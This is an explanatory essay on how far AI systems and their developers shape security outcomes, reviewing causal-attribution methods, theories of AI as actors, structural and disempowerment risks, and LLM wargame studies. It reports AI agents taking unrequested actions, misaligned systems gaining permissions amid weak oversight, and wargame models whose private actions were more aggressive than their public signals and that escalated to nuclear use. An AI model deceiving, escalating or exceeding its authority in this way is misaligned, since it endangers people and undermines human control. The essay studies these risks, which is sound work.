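# How far AI systems and their developers shape security outcomes independently of users and governments

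## What it means for an AI system to affect security apart from its user

Armies, intelligence services and cybersecurity firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift reports, pick out targets, plan operations and find weaknesses in software. Two claims concern AI's effect on security outcomes, meaning changes in whether or how anyone attacks, defends or coerces states and people, or in the resources and losses involved. The claim about systems is that a capable AI system can affect these outcomes as much as its users do, once armies, networks and institutions depend on it. The claim about companies is that the few firms that build the strongest AI can change global security faster than governments can. Both claims challenge the view that AI is a tool and its user is responsible for the results, which is a natural view because a person usually gives an instruction and the software carries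 it out.

Both claims have bold versions. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, might behave with enough agency to count as an independent actor in world affairs. The claim about systems doesn't need to go that far, since software can shift an outcome without being an independent actor. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy [GCSP], 2026) is more cautious. It describes a move from passive tools towards software that chooses and takes courses of action on a person's behalf, but it found in April 2026 that many such applications were still experimental.

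Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, writes that AI companies increasingly rival nation-states in influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* offers a reason: states need the leading laboratories as partners, because the laboratories hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the knowledge of where those models are strong or weak. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, raises a serious doubt. The senior national security figures interviewed for it often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If Danzig is right, security outcomes depend in large part on the organisation adopting the system, which weakens both claims.

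### Who stands between a model and an outcome

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. People use models through AI systems, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) distinguish from models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter on what the model may produce.

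Suppose a naval officer asks an AI system for options during a stand-off at sea. The developer is the company that trained the model, and that training determined much of how the model responds to such a question. A frontier developer is one of the few that train the most capable models. The operator is the navy, which deployed the system, connected it to certain data and set limits on what it may do. The user is the officer, who gives the instruction. The people on the other ship have none of these roles and had no say in how the system was trained, deployed or used.

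How independently the system acts depends a good deal on what the operator allows. Software that only analyses data and suggests options for the officer to accept or reject is a decision-support system, while software that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools without waiting for an instruction at each one, is an AI agent. The navy can also keep a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each action before the system carries it out.

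These roles can overlap or disappear. A company that runs its own model is both developer and operator. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, loses most of its control over the model once it is released, because others can use and alter it without restriction, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes.

### Measuring influence by comparison

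An AI system's independent influence is how much an outcome changes when the system is replaced but the user, goal and situation stay the same. The user's influence can be found by giving the same system to a different user, with the goal and situation unchanged.

Any measure of an AI system's separate effect on security depends on the comparison used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It defines an uplift study as a test of how people perform with AI against a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Comparing one model with another measures something different from comparing AI with no AI. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) likewise uses a mathematical definition in which an action has a degree of blameworthiness only relative to an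 alternative action, with a discount that reflects the cost of deciding under each.

In this example with invented figures, a cautious user and an aggressive user each face many crises with the help of model A or model B. The percentages are the share of crises that end in escalation, a step that makes a conflict more intense, such as going from threats to force.

| | Model A | Model B | Effect of changing the model |
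|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious user | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Aggressive user | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Effect of changing the user | 20 points | 50 points | |

Switching from model A to model B adds 10 percentage points with the cautious user and 40 with the aggressive user, an average of 25. Switching from the cautious to the aggressive user adds 20 points under model A and 50 under model B, an average of 35. On average, the model matters somewhat less than the user, but the model's effect with the aggressive user (40) is twice the user's effect under model A (20).

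The effects of model and user are hard to separate because each makes the other's larger. Going from the calmest pairing of model and user to the most dangerous one raises escalation by 60 points. The model accounts for 10 of those points if it is changed first, but 40 if the user is changed first. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an article on heredity first published in 1974, illustrates the general problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more.

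Averaging does not settle whether the user or the model matters more, because the averages depend on how common each kind of user and model is. Lewontin showed this for genes and environments, and the same applies here. The averages of 25 and 35 assume an even mix of users and of models. Suppose instead that nine in ten users are aggressive and nine in ten systems in use are model A. The model's average effect is now 37 points and the user's is 23, so the model has the larger effect, although none of the four escalation rates has changed. There is also no common scale for comparing the difference between two users with the difference between two models, and a more reckless second user would have made the user look more important.

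Formal methods can still divide an effect among the agents involved. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) considers a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient over time. It separates the part of an action's effect that runs through the agents' later decisions from the part that runs through the changing state of the case. It then divides the first part among the agents using a set of axioms, so the result holds only for someone who accepts those axioms.

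A related disagreement is whether a system can be dangerous in itself. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) asks which properties make some systems more dangerous independently of their operator and context, and points to work on agency and power-seeking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that risks also come from a model's interactions with people, organisations and other technology. The invented figures are consistent with both views. Model B is worse with either user, which looks like a property of the model, but how much worse depends on the user.

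The test can find a difference between systems even when neither disobeys anyone. For example, model B may simply carry out aggressive orders more competently than model A. And since a model's behaviour comes largely from its training, swapping models also swaps one developer's choices for another's, so influence that is independent of the user may still come from the people who developed the model.

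### Three routes of influence

An AI system can affect security apart from its user by doing something nobody asked for. For example, an agent told to test one company's network might also break into a supplier's. The cause may be misalignment, where the system pursues something its developer or user didn't intend, or it may be a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a mistake with an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The paper treats misuse separately because the user asks for the harm. Systems can still differ in how they respond to misuse, since one may refuse a request that another fulfils.

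**Shaping the user's choice.** The person decides, but relies on what the system presents. For example, an early-warning display may show missiles that nobody launched, leading the duty officer to pass the alarm upward. The system's influence is strengthened by automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and weakened by algorithm aversion, which is rejecting that advice when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that users often trust new technologies too much during a period of hype and too little later, so a system's influence may depend on its reputation as much as its quality. The same article holds that psychology and organisational behaviour will matter more than the technology itself. Its best-known case supports this view. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a similar false alarm and reported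 a malfunction instead of an attack, when a different officer might have started a nuclear war.

An AI system can change what others do just by existing, or by being believed to exist. For example, if a state fears that AI can find its submarines, it may prepare to fire its missiles sooner. This is a structural effect, meaning that it changes the incentives or options of everyone in a situation without any single user choosing that change. The idea comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who found in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that discussions of accidents and misuse focused on the last step before a harm. They draw a parallel with the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring about the First World War, even though the trains ran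 as intended. They also give a nuclear example. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If AI seems to threaten that ability, even a defensive state comes under pressure to escalate first, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, while navies plan submarines to last for decades. The evidence for AI agents in particular is thin. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call on, describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

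The comparison test does not work equally well on all of these. Researchers can swap the model behind an agent or a warning display and observe what changes. But swapping the model one navy uses does little to reduce a fear that every navy shares. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that in such situations a change in one party's behaviour leaves the risk roughly unchanged. The test would have to compare a world with the technology to a world without it, which nobody can do.

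### Cause, intention and responsibility

Saying that an AI system caused an escalation means that things would have gone differently with another system, or with none. The system need not have intended the result, just as a faulty altimeter can cause a crash without any intent. Causation also doesn't settle who is responsible. A commander who fields an untested system may be responsible for a disaster that nobody wanted.

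People distinguish how much difference a party made to an outcome from how much blame it deserves. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 87 for blame and the AI system 47. But their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without the user did not differ significantly from their estimates without the AI system.

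When the user had asked only for money and the AI system chose the hacking, the ratings reversed, with the AI system rated 80 as a cause and the user 51. Letting the AI system choose the goal as well barely changed the ratings. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI system ordered the hack and a human obeyed, and participants then rated the human as the greater cause. Adding a negligent developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI system's. These results concern what people think about a fictional theft, so they cannot show what AI systems do in a crisis. But they are a reason not to infer a party's influence from how much people blame it. Courts face a similar problem, since liability normally requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant, and in a long chain of causes that is true of many parties.

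Philosophical theories of agency address whether software can intend anything, but engineers tend to use looser terms. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model has merely learned, like an instinct. This definition is adequate for sorting failures by remedy but is a poor basis for assigning guilt.

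### What different kinds of evidence can isolate

Simulated crises come closest to the invented example. Researchers can keep the scenario and the instructions the same, change the model and count escalations. They cannot learn this way whether a government would ever hand such a decision to a model, or how its officers would respond to the advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", meaning that test results alone do not reliably predict risk in the world. Experiments on people provide part of the missing evidence, because researchers can vary the advice at random and measure how far choices follow it, but the participants are not making real decisions about whether to kill.

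Wartime use of AI involves real stakes, but nobody can fight the same war again without the software to see what difference it made. In nuclear forces there is little use to observe, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that an empirical assessment is not yet possible. Incident reports can establish that a system took an action nobody requested, but they rarely show whether another model would have done the same. They also rarely show how often such actions occur, because that requires counting the times nothing went wrong.

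A rough way to test one company's influence is to ask what would have happened if it had held back. If a rival would have made the same discovery a few weeks later, the industry had more influence than the firm. Disputes with governments show who gave way on a particular occasion, but a company that wins a contract dispute has not necessarily changed how anyone fights. Forecasts can estimate effects across many countries and years, which no experiment can, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about how fast AI improves and governments react.

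## Theories of AI systems as causes and actors in world politics

Scholars of international relations were arguing about non-human actors long before AI. Most treat the state as an actor with aims of its own, though Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that they have generally defended this assumption poorly. Many have seen organisations such as the United Nations only as instruments of their member states. A growing number now treat such organisations as actors too, but few explain how an organisation becomes one. AI systems raise the same question of how something non-human becomes an actor.

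### A person with a gun

The sociologist Bruno Latour approached the problem by asking what a gun adds to a shooting. In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) set out to "give activity back to objects". He developed the gun example in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his later book *Pandora's Hope*. The example starts from two American slogans. Gun control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) replies that people kill people, which implies that the gun is a neutral carrier of its owner's will.

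Latour considers a person who cannot reach a goal unaided and uses a tool. Together, the person and tool may pursue the person's original goal, as the NRA assumes, or the purpose built into the tool. More often, Latour thinks, they pursue a goal that neither had before. For example, someone who wanted only to hurt another person picks up a gun and now wants to kill. The gun also changes, from a sporting gun into a weapon. Latour concludes that the person and tool together are the actor and share responsibility. He applies the same reasoning to large organisations, writing that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies", because a flight takes airfields and crews as well as a bomber.

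Applied to software, Latour's argument means that an officer using a decision-support system may want something that the officer would not have wanted alone. For example, an officer who planned only to shadow a foreign ship could change the plan after seeing "disable the engines" ranked among the options, even though no developer trained the model to attack ships. Latour rejects both the myth that tools are neutral and the opposite myth that technology follows a destiny no human can master.

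Latour's argument is too broad because it applies to any object. A map or a radio also makes a new combination with the officer who holds it, so Latour gives no reason to single out AI and no way to measure how much each part contributed. Nor does he fully refute the NRA's position, because if the gunman would have killed anyway, the gun only made the killing quicker. Whether a tool changes its user's aims or only helps the user achieve them faster is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between tools.

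### What a moral agent would need

Erskine asks the narrower question of who in world politics can have duties and deserve blame. On this account, a moral agent can deliberate, foresee the likely results of its actions, weigh its reasons and act accordingly. Most adults can do this. Erskine argues that many formal organisations can too, and calls them institutional moral agents. Such an organisation has an identity beyond that of its members, lasts over time and conceives of itself as a unit. It also has a procedure that can commit it to a policy some or even all of its members oppose, and the means to carry that policy out. Moral agency in this sense does not require consciousness or emotion, so a machine could in principle qualify. Erskine calls such a machine a synthetic moral agent.

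Erskine argues that no present system qualifies as a synthetic moral agent because none has "reflexive autonomy". The US Navy's Phalanx ship-defence system can search for, track and engage a target by itself, but its autonomy is only reactive. A synthetic moral agent would have to examine the aims its programmers gave it, revise them and act for its own reasons. Until a machine can do that, it remains a tool for carrying out the plans of its engineers and operators.

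Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, maintain this view for newer systems. They argue that language models only imitate deliberation because they work by predicting the next symbol. This premise is weak because it describes the form of a model's output but not how the model produces it, and developers also train models on whether their answers are correct. Erskine's own account of institutions raises a harder objection. Founders write a state's constitution, yet Erskine credits the state with reasons of its own because it can reflect on its rules and amend them. An AI agent that rewrites its own plans and instructions seems to meet part of this standard. Erskine could answer that the agent revises only its means and keeps the aims its developer gave it. That may well be true of current agents, but it is difficult to establish.

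Even if AI systems lack moral agency and so cannot deserve blame, they might still help to start a war. Erskine distinguishes moral agency from agency in general, since small children and animals act with a purpose but nobody assigns them duties. Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI systems could contribute to war. First, automated defences could respond to a cyberattack, or uncrewed submarines could react to each other, before any leader has chosen to fight. Second, a decision-support system could provide predictions to leaders who still make the final decision.

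They mainly fear that leaders will mistake imitation for judgement and hand over responsibility. Erskine recounts the test of a many-legged robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by stepping on them. The colonel in charge stopped the test as inhumane when the robot was dragging itself forward on its last leg. A minister might plausibly make a similar mistake and credit a fluent chatbot with wisdom.

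### Are opacity and dependence enough?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems already form a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which does what it likes while everyone else adjusts. They set aside questions about minds and morals.

One theory of AI systems as actors is based on an analogy with corporations. Courts and governments came to treat corporations as actors because others already had to bargain with them, regulate them and hold them to account, and nobody had to show that a corporation had a soul. By the same reasoning, an entity is an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. On this view, some AI systems meet these conditions and are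 therefore actors. For example, a bank that freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it is responding to another actor's decision.

Of the qualities they list, opacity and dependence (which they call infrastructural embeddedness) matter most here. A system is opaque when even its designers cannot fully trace how it reached its output, so others can only observe it and react. An organisation becomes dependent on a system as it redesigns its procedures and trains its staff around the system, until removing it would be very disruptive.

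These two qualities are not enough to make something an actor, even on the paper's own terms. Markets are opaque and modern states depend on them, yet Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues deny that markets are actors, because a market has no clear boundary and produces no decision that anyone can trace to a single source. Adding traceable decisions as a third condition is still not enough. Nobody can predict the results of a military draft lottery, the army depends on it for recruits, and young people plan their lives around it and cannot lawfully ignore it. The lottery meets all three conditions, but the actor is surely the government that ordered the draw.

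Replacing one AI system with another may change the pattern of security outcomes, and the comparison test measures that change. Replacing the drum in a draft lottery changes who goes to war, but not in any systematic way, because the drum has no tendency of its own. Having a tendency makes something a cause but not necessarily an actor, since even a badly adjusted rifle sight has one. An actor plausibly must also adjust its behaviour to keep pursuing an end when something blocks the way. AI agents do this to some degree, but a fraud-scoring system does not. Whether or not a system is an actor, opacity makes its errors harder to catch, and dependence on it makes it harder to remove.

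Some cases in *The Digital Gorilla* count against its thesis. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that AI's legitimacy is fragile and "entirely derivative" of the people and institutions behind it. A corporation's authority also derives from law, but unlike the grading algorithm, a corporation can hire lawyers and defend itself.

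A third case fits the thesis better. The British welfare department paused parts of a fraud-detection system that had wrongly flagged about 200,000 claims, but kept using the underlying logic. On armed force, the paper predicts that states will regain dominance in a crisis. But if its enemy uses similar software, an army might find its own harder to give up than an education ministry did.

### Accident, misuse and structure

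Zwetsloot and Dafoe address this dependence on what rivals do. They distinguish three kinds of risk by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. With misuse, it is the person with bad motives, such as someone who spreads fake videos to disrupt politics. With an accident, it is the engineer, who could have been more careful or competent, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. With a structural risk, it is no single person, and they compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

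Structural pressures such as competition also affect how people build AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

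The Uber case also shows a weakness in the scheme, since the crash was an accident, arguably negligence, and also a product of incentives. The categories are more useful as questions to ask about any failure than as a way to classify failures. A structural explanation can also be used to excuse specific people's decisions, such as the engineers' decision to turn off that brake.

The structural argument about armies is often that rivalry rewards speed, acting faster leaves less time for review, and shorter review shifts decisions to machines. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

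In a hypothetical air-defence unit, five officers check alarms at two minutes each, so they can handle 150 an hour. Then a rival fields cheap drones that set off 600 alarms an hour. If the officers check them all, each alarm gets 30 seconds, little more than a glance. The commander can find fifteen more officers, accept that some drones will get through, or let the software handle the clearest cases alone. If the commander chooses the software, the unit responds faster, and the rival's commander faces the same choice. Machines then make some of the decisions, even though nobody involved wanted this and the software worked as intended.

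*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds a reason why the process may be hard to reverse. As AI systems take over more of an operation, the operation becomes too complex and opaque for people to oversee, so even a commander who wants to resume control may be unable to. As a remedy, the paper suggests that each state could insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

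Any step in this causal chain can fail. Speed matters much more in stopping a missile than in deciding whether to go to war, where a delay of some hours may be an advantage. States can also refuse an efficient weapon. According to *On Guns and other Devices*, Japan's feudal rulers outlawed guns, apparently because an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai and so threaten aristocratic rule. But soon after Japan opened to the world, a citizen army with rifles put down a samurai rebellion. The timing suggests that states can refuse a weapon more easily when they have few foreign rivals to worry about, as the structural argument predicts.

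### Gradual loss of control, and smaller wars

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from armies to whole societies. They assume that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps more because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI replaces human work across the economy and government, states everywhere will need their citizens less, and human influence may shrink as a result, possibly for good, even if no AI system seizes power.

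Their account of the security forces bears most directly on coercion. A government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it draws its police and soldiers, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automation weakens both checks, and better surveillance makes protest easier to stop. Competition with other states pushes governments to automate, and so does the wish for control, since an obedient machine does not build a power base or object on grounds of conscience.

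Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as driving society. Its feedback only makes things worse, and society moves towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Fear of AI could produce mass movements, bans or violent conflict long before machines take over much.

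This criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They support this political forecast with proposed mechanisms more than evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and that people lose influence permanently only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining it. Jedlička's alternative is still worrying for security, because it replaces a quiet decline with open conflict over what people expect AI to do.

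The decline might also begin before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, competition will make that kind of work more common. This resembles Latour's example of a person with a gun, with market or military pressure added.

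War could speed up the transfer of power to AI systems. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers. A long war drains a weak state of officials and officers, and the government uses AI to fill the gaps in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. To make the AI useful, the government grants it riskier permissions, such as access to secret data or the power to issue commands without approval. A misaligned system would then have more information and power, with fewer people watching it. Outsiders may struggle to see what is happening in a war zone, to trace a failure to the AI system, or to get close enough to shut the system down.

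Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not estimate the size of the risk. The risk depends on states in such wars obtaining highly capable models, perhaps open-weight ones. The paper also gives good reasons for doubt. Governments at war may become more wary of unpredictable systems, since a failure could be disastrous, and AI might strengthen a weak bureaucracy by improving its records or reducing corruption.

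They have a firmer case that smaller wars can lead to larger ones. Their model multiplies the rate of smaller wars by three probabilities: that great powers join on opposite sides, that the conflict then escalates towards direct confrontation, and that efforts to calm it fail. They count no Cold War proxy conflicts that became great-power wars, and attribute this partly to leaders having hours to decide. AI could shorten that time, which connects their argument to the chain from rivalry to speed.

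### AI as a tool of institutions

On the opposing view, AI's military effects come from orders, doctrine and organisation. The economic version of this view starts from the premise that AI makes prediction much easier. Predictions are of little use without good data and sound judgement about what to do with them, and both come from people and institutions. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example that a machine may predict rain, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. Companies such as Amazon and FedEx can supply the data and the judgement, but *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that war often lacks the conditions that make commercial AI work, because security competition is complex and uncertain. The same software will therefore help some armies much more than others, depending on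 their institutions.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, compares military automation to the gunpowder and aviation revolutions, which required major changes beyond the weapons themselves. King, in *AI, Automation, and War*, goes further and describes AI as "a manifestation of collective human expertise". The tool view also has a moral side. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a model of war based on automated targeting and efficiency is arguably a cover for institutional power. Calling the software an actor could further obscure that power. Erskine, whose approach has little in common with the economists', has a similar worry about leaders who shed responsibility.

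The umbrella example is less convincing than it was, however, because it assumes that software only predicts and leaves judgement to people. A decision-support system may also recommend the umbrella, and an AI agent told to keep its user dry could order one. Such systems supply some of the judgement that the economic argument reserves for people. An article in Lawfare disputes the expectation, held by those who see AI as a "normal technology", that institutional caution will slow adoption. It argues that armies are not following the private sector's pattern, and cites the reported use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the start of US operations in Iran.

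Supporters of the tool view also sometimes overstate what it proves. Even if AI's effect depends on the institution that uses it, that effect can still be large. The quality of an army's doctrine may decide whether an AI system helps or harms it, but differences between systems can still matter.

### Observations that would separate the views

A strict tool view predicts that new orders or doctrine will change an army's results, but that replacing one competent AI system with another under the same orders will change little. Large differences between such systems would be strong evidence against this view, while small differences would support it only for the tasks and systems compared.

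Testing Latour's claim that tools change their users' goals requires a record of those goals beforehand. Commanders in an exercise could write down their aims before seeing the software's options. The software has served as a tool if they then pursue the same aims faster, but has changed their goals if they begin to want strikes they had not considered. A second group would need to get the same facts from human staff, because new information can change people's goals whatever its source.

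To test the claim in *The Digital Gorilla*, a headquarters could switch a system off without warning and measure how long normal work takes to resume. A long disruption would show that the headquarters depended on the system but, as with the draft lottery, would not show that the system was an actor. It would be stronger evidence if the running system found new ways to reach a goal after its operators had blocked the old ones.

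If the structural argument is right, armies should delegate most to machines where an opponent is fast, as in missile defence, and less where no such opponent exists. If armies without fast rivals hand over decisions just as readily, cost or fashion is a better explanation than rivalry. If governments regularly take back the permissions they have given machines after a scandal or a ceasefire, that would support Jedlička's emphasis on resistance; if permissions keep growing despite repeated failures, Kulveit and colleagues have the better case. Records of these permissions could also be used to test whether smaller wars loosen control, but armies have little reason to publish them.

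Erskine's criterion is the hardest to observe. A system that refuses an order might be revising its aims for its own reasons, or its developer might have trained it to refuse, and the two can look the same from the outside.

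## Simulated crises in which AI models make the decisions

Researchers can use wargames to test the strict tool view, which holds that replacing one competent AI system with another should change little. In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or commanders in an invented crisis and decide what to do under set rules. Language models can read a briefing and respond in writing, so they can serve as players.

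In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites this report and examines what language models would do if they ran a country's foreign policy unsupervised.

### Two experiments from 2024

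Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days of dealings between eight invented nations loosely modelled on real countries. One model played all eight. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and GPT-3.5 then wrote a summary of the consequences for all of them to read. The researchers calculated a daily escalation score for each nation by weighting its actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

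The study tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack. From the quiet start, GPT-3.5 averaged a score of about 21 and GPT-4 about 10, while Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 averaged less than 5. Starting with the invasion changed each model's average by about two points or less, so the choice of model mattered much more than the opening events. Nuclear strikes were rare, making up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and none for GPT-4 or Claude 2.0. But scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day, and the study found no reliable way to predict when.

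The fifth model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human ratings that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of its actions in the scenario with the quiet start. It once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison with the finished GPT-4 is imperfect because GPT-4-Base can read less text at once, so the researchers had to leave out the record of past actions, although their checks suggested that this made little difference. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that much of a model's restraint comes from what its developer does late in training.

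The same model played all eight nations in each simulation, so a model prone to escalate faced seven copies of itself. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 therefore reflects a change of model in every nation at once. If only one government switched from one model to the other, the effect might be larger or smaller.

The simulation also had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and split them into 48 teams. Each team advised a US president on a stand-off near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. By the second of two moves, a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately by writing a discussion among six imaginary team members and then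 choosing a response.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Here, "about as often" means that a statistical test found no significant difference, which doesn't show that the rates were the same. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI-enabled weapon run fully automatically.

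The president's priorities in the briefing were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included these priorities, perhaps because protecting American lives came first. The imaginary players' personalities had no significant effect, even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Lamparth and colleagues complain of a "farcical harmony" in the discussions. These models are therefore poor substitutes for people who disagree, and using them to estimate how much the character of a real team matters would be a mistake.

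Later work uses different models and has changed much of the method. A tournament in early 2026 pitted different models against each other over many turns. A large set of standard questions has since let researchers measure how much the models' answers change when the country or the wording changes, and how much they vary when the same question is repeated.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. State Alpha had better technology and far more warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

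On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously. They had 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical value. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, a limited strike with tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for military targets in the area of fighting) was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

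Payne also built in random accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, which begin with merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the action had a 5% to 15% chance of being moved one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew that the move was accidental.

Separating signals from actions made it possible to measure deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats and the first nuclear strikes lie, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, so its signals gave opponents little information about what it would do.

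Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games (12 of 14 results), Gemini in 79% (11) and GPT-5.2 in 64% (9). A game that a model played against itself counts as two results. The figures may overstate actual use, because they include two kinds of threat that rank above a tactical strike on the escalation ladder. With so few results, the differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

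No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. When the models de-escalated, they used less force but offered no concessions.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, three steps below, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident turned those strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Counting only outcomes would make GPT-5.2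 look like the model most likely to start an all-out nuclear war, although it never chose one. But accidents also happen in real crises, so escalating to the step below all-out war is dangerous whatever the intention.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest action was 175 in open-ended games, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline, halfway between threatening cities and the final warning. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended results and in all eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and the results were independent, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Claude's median was near 850 in both kinds of game.

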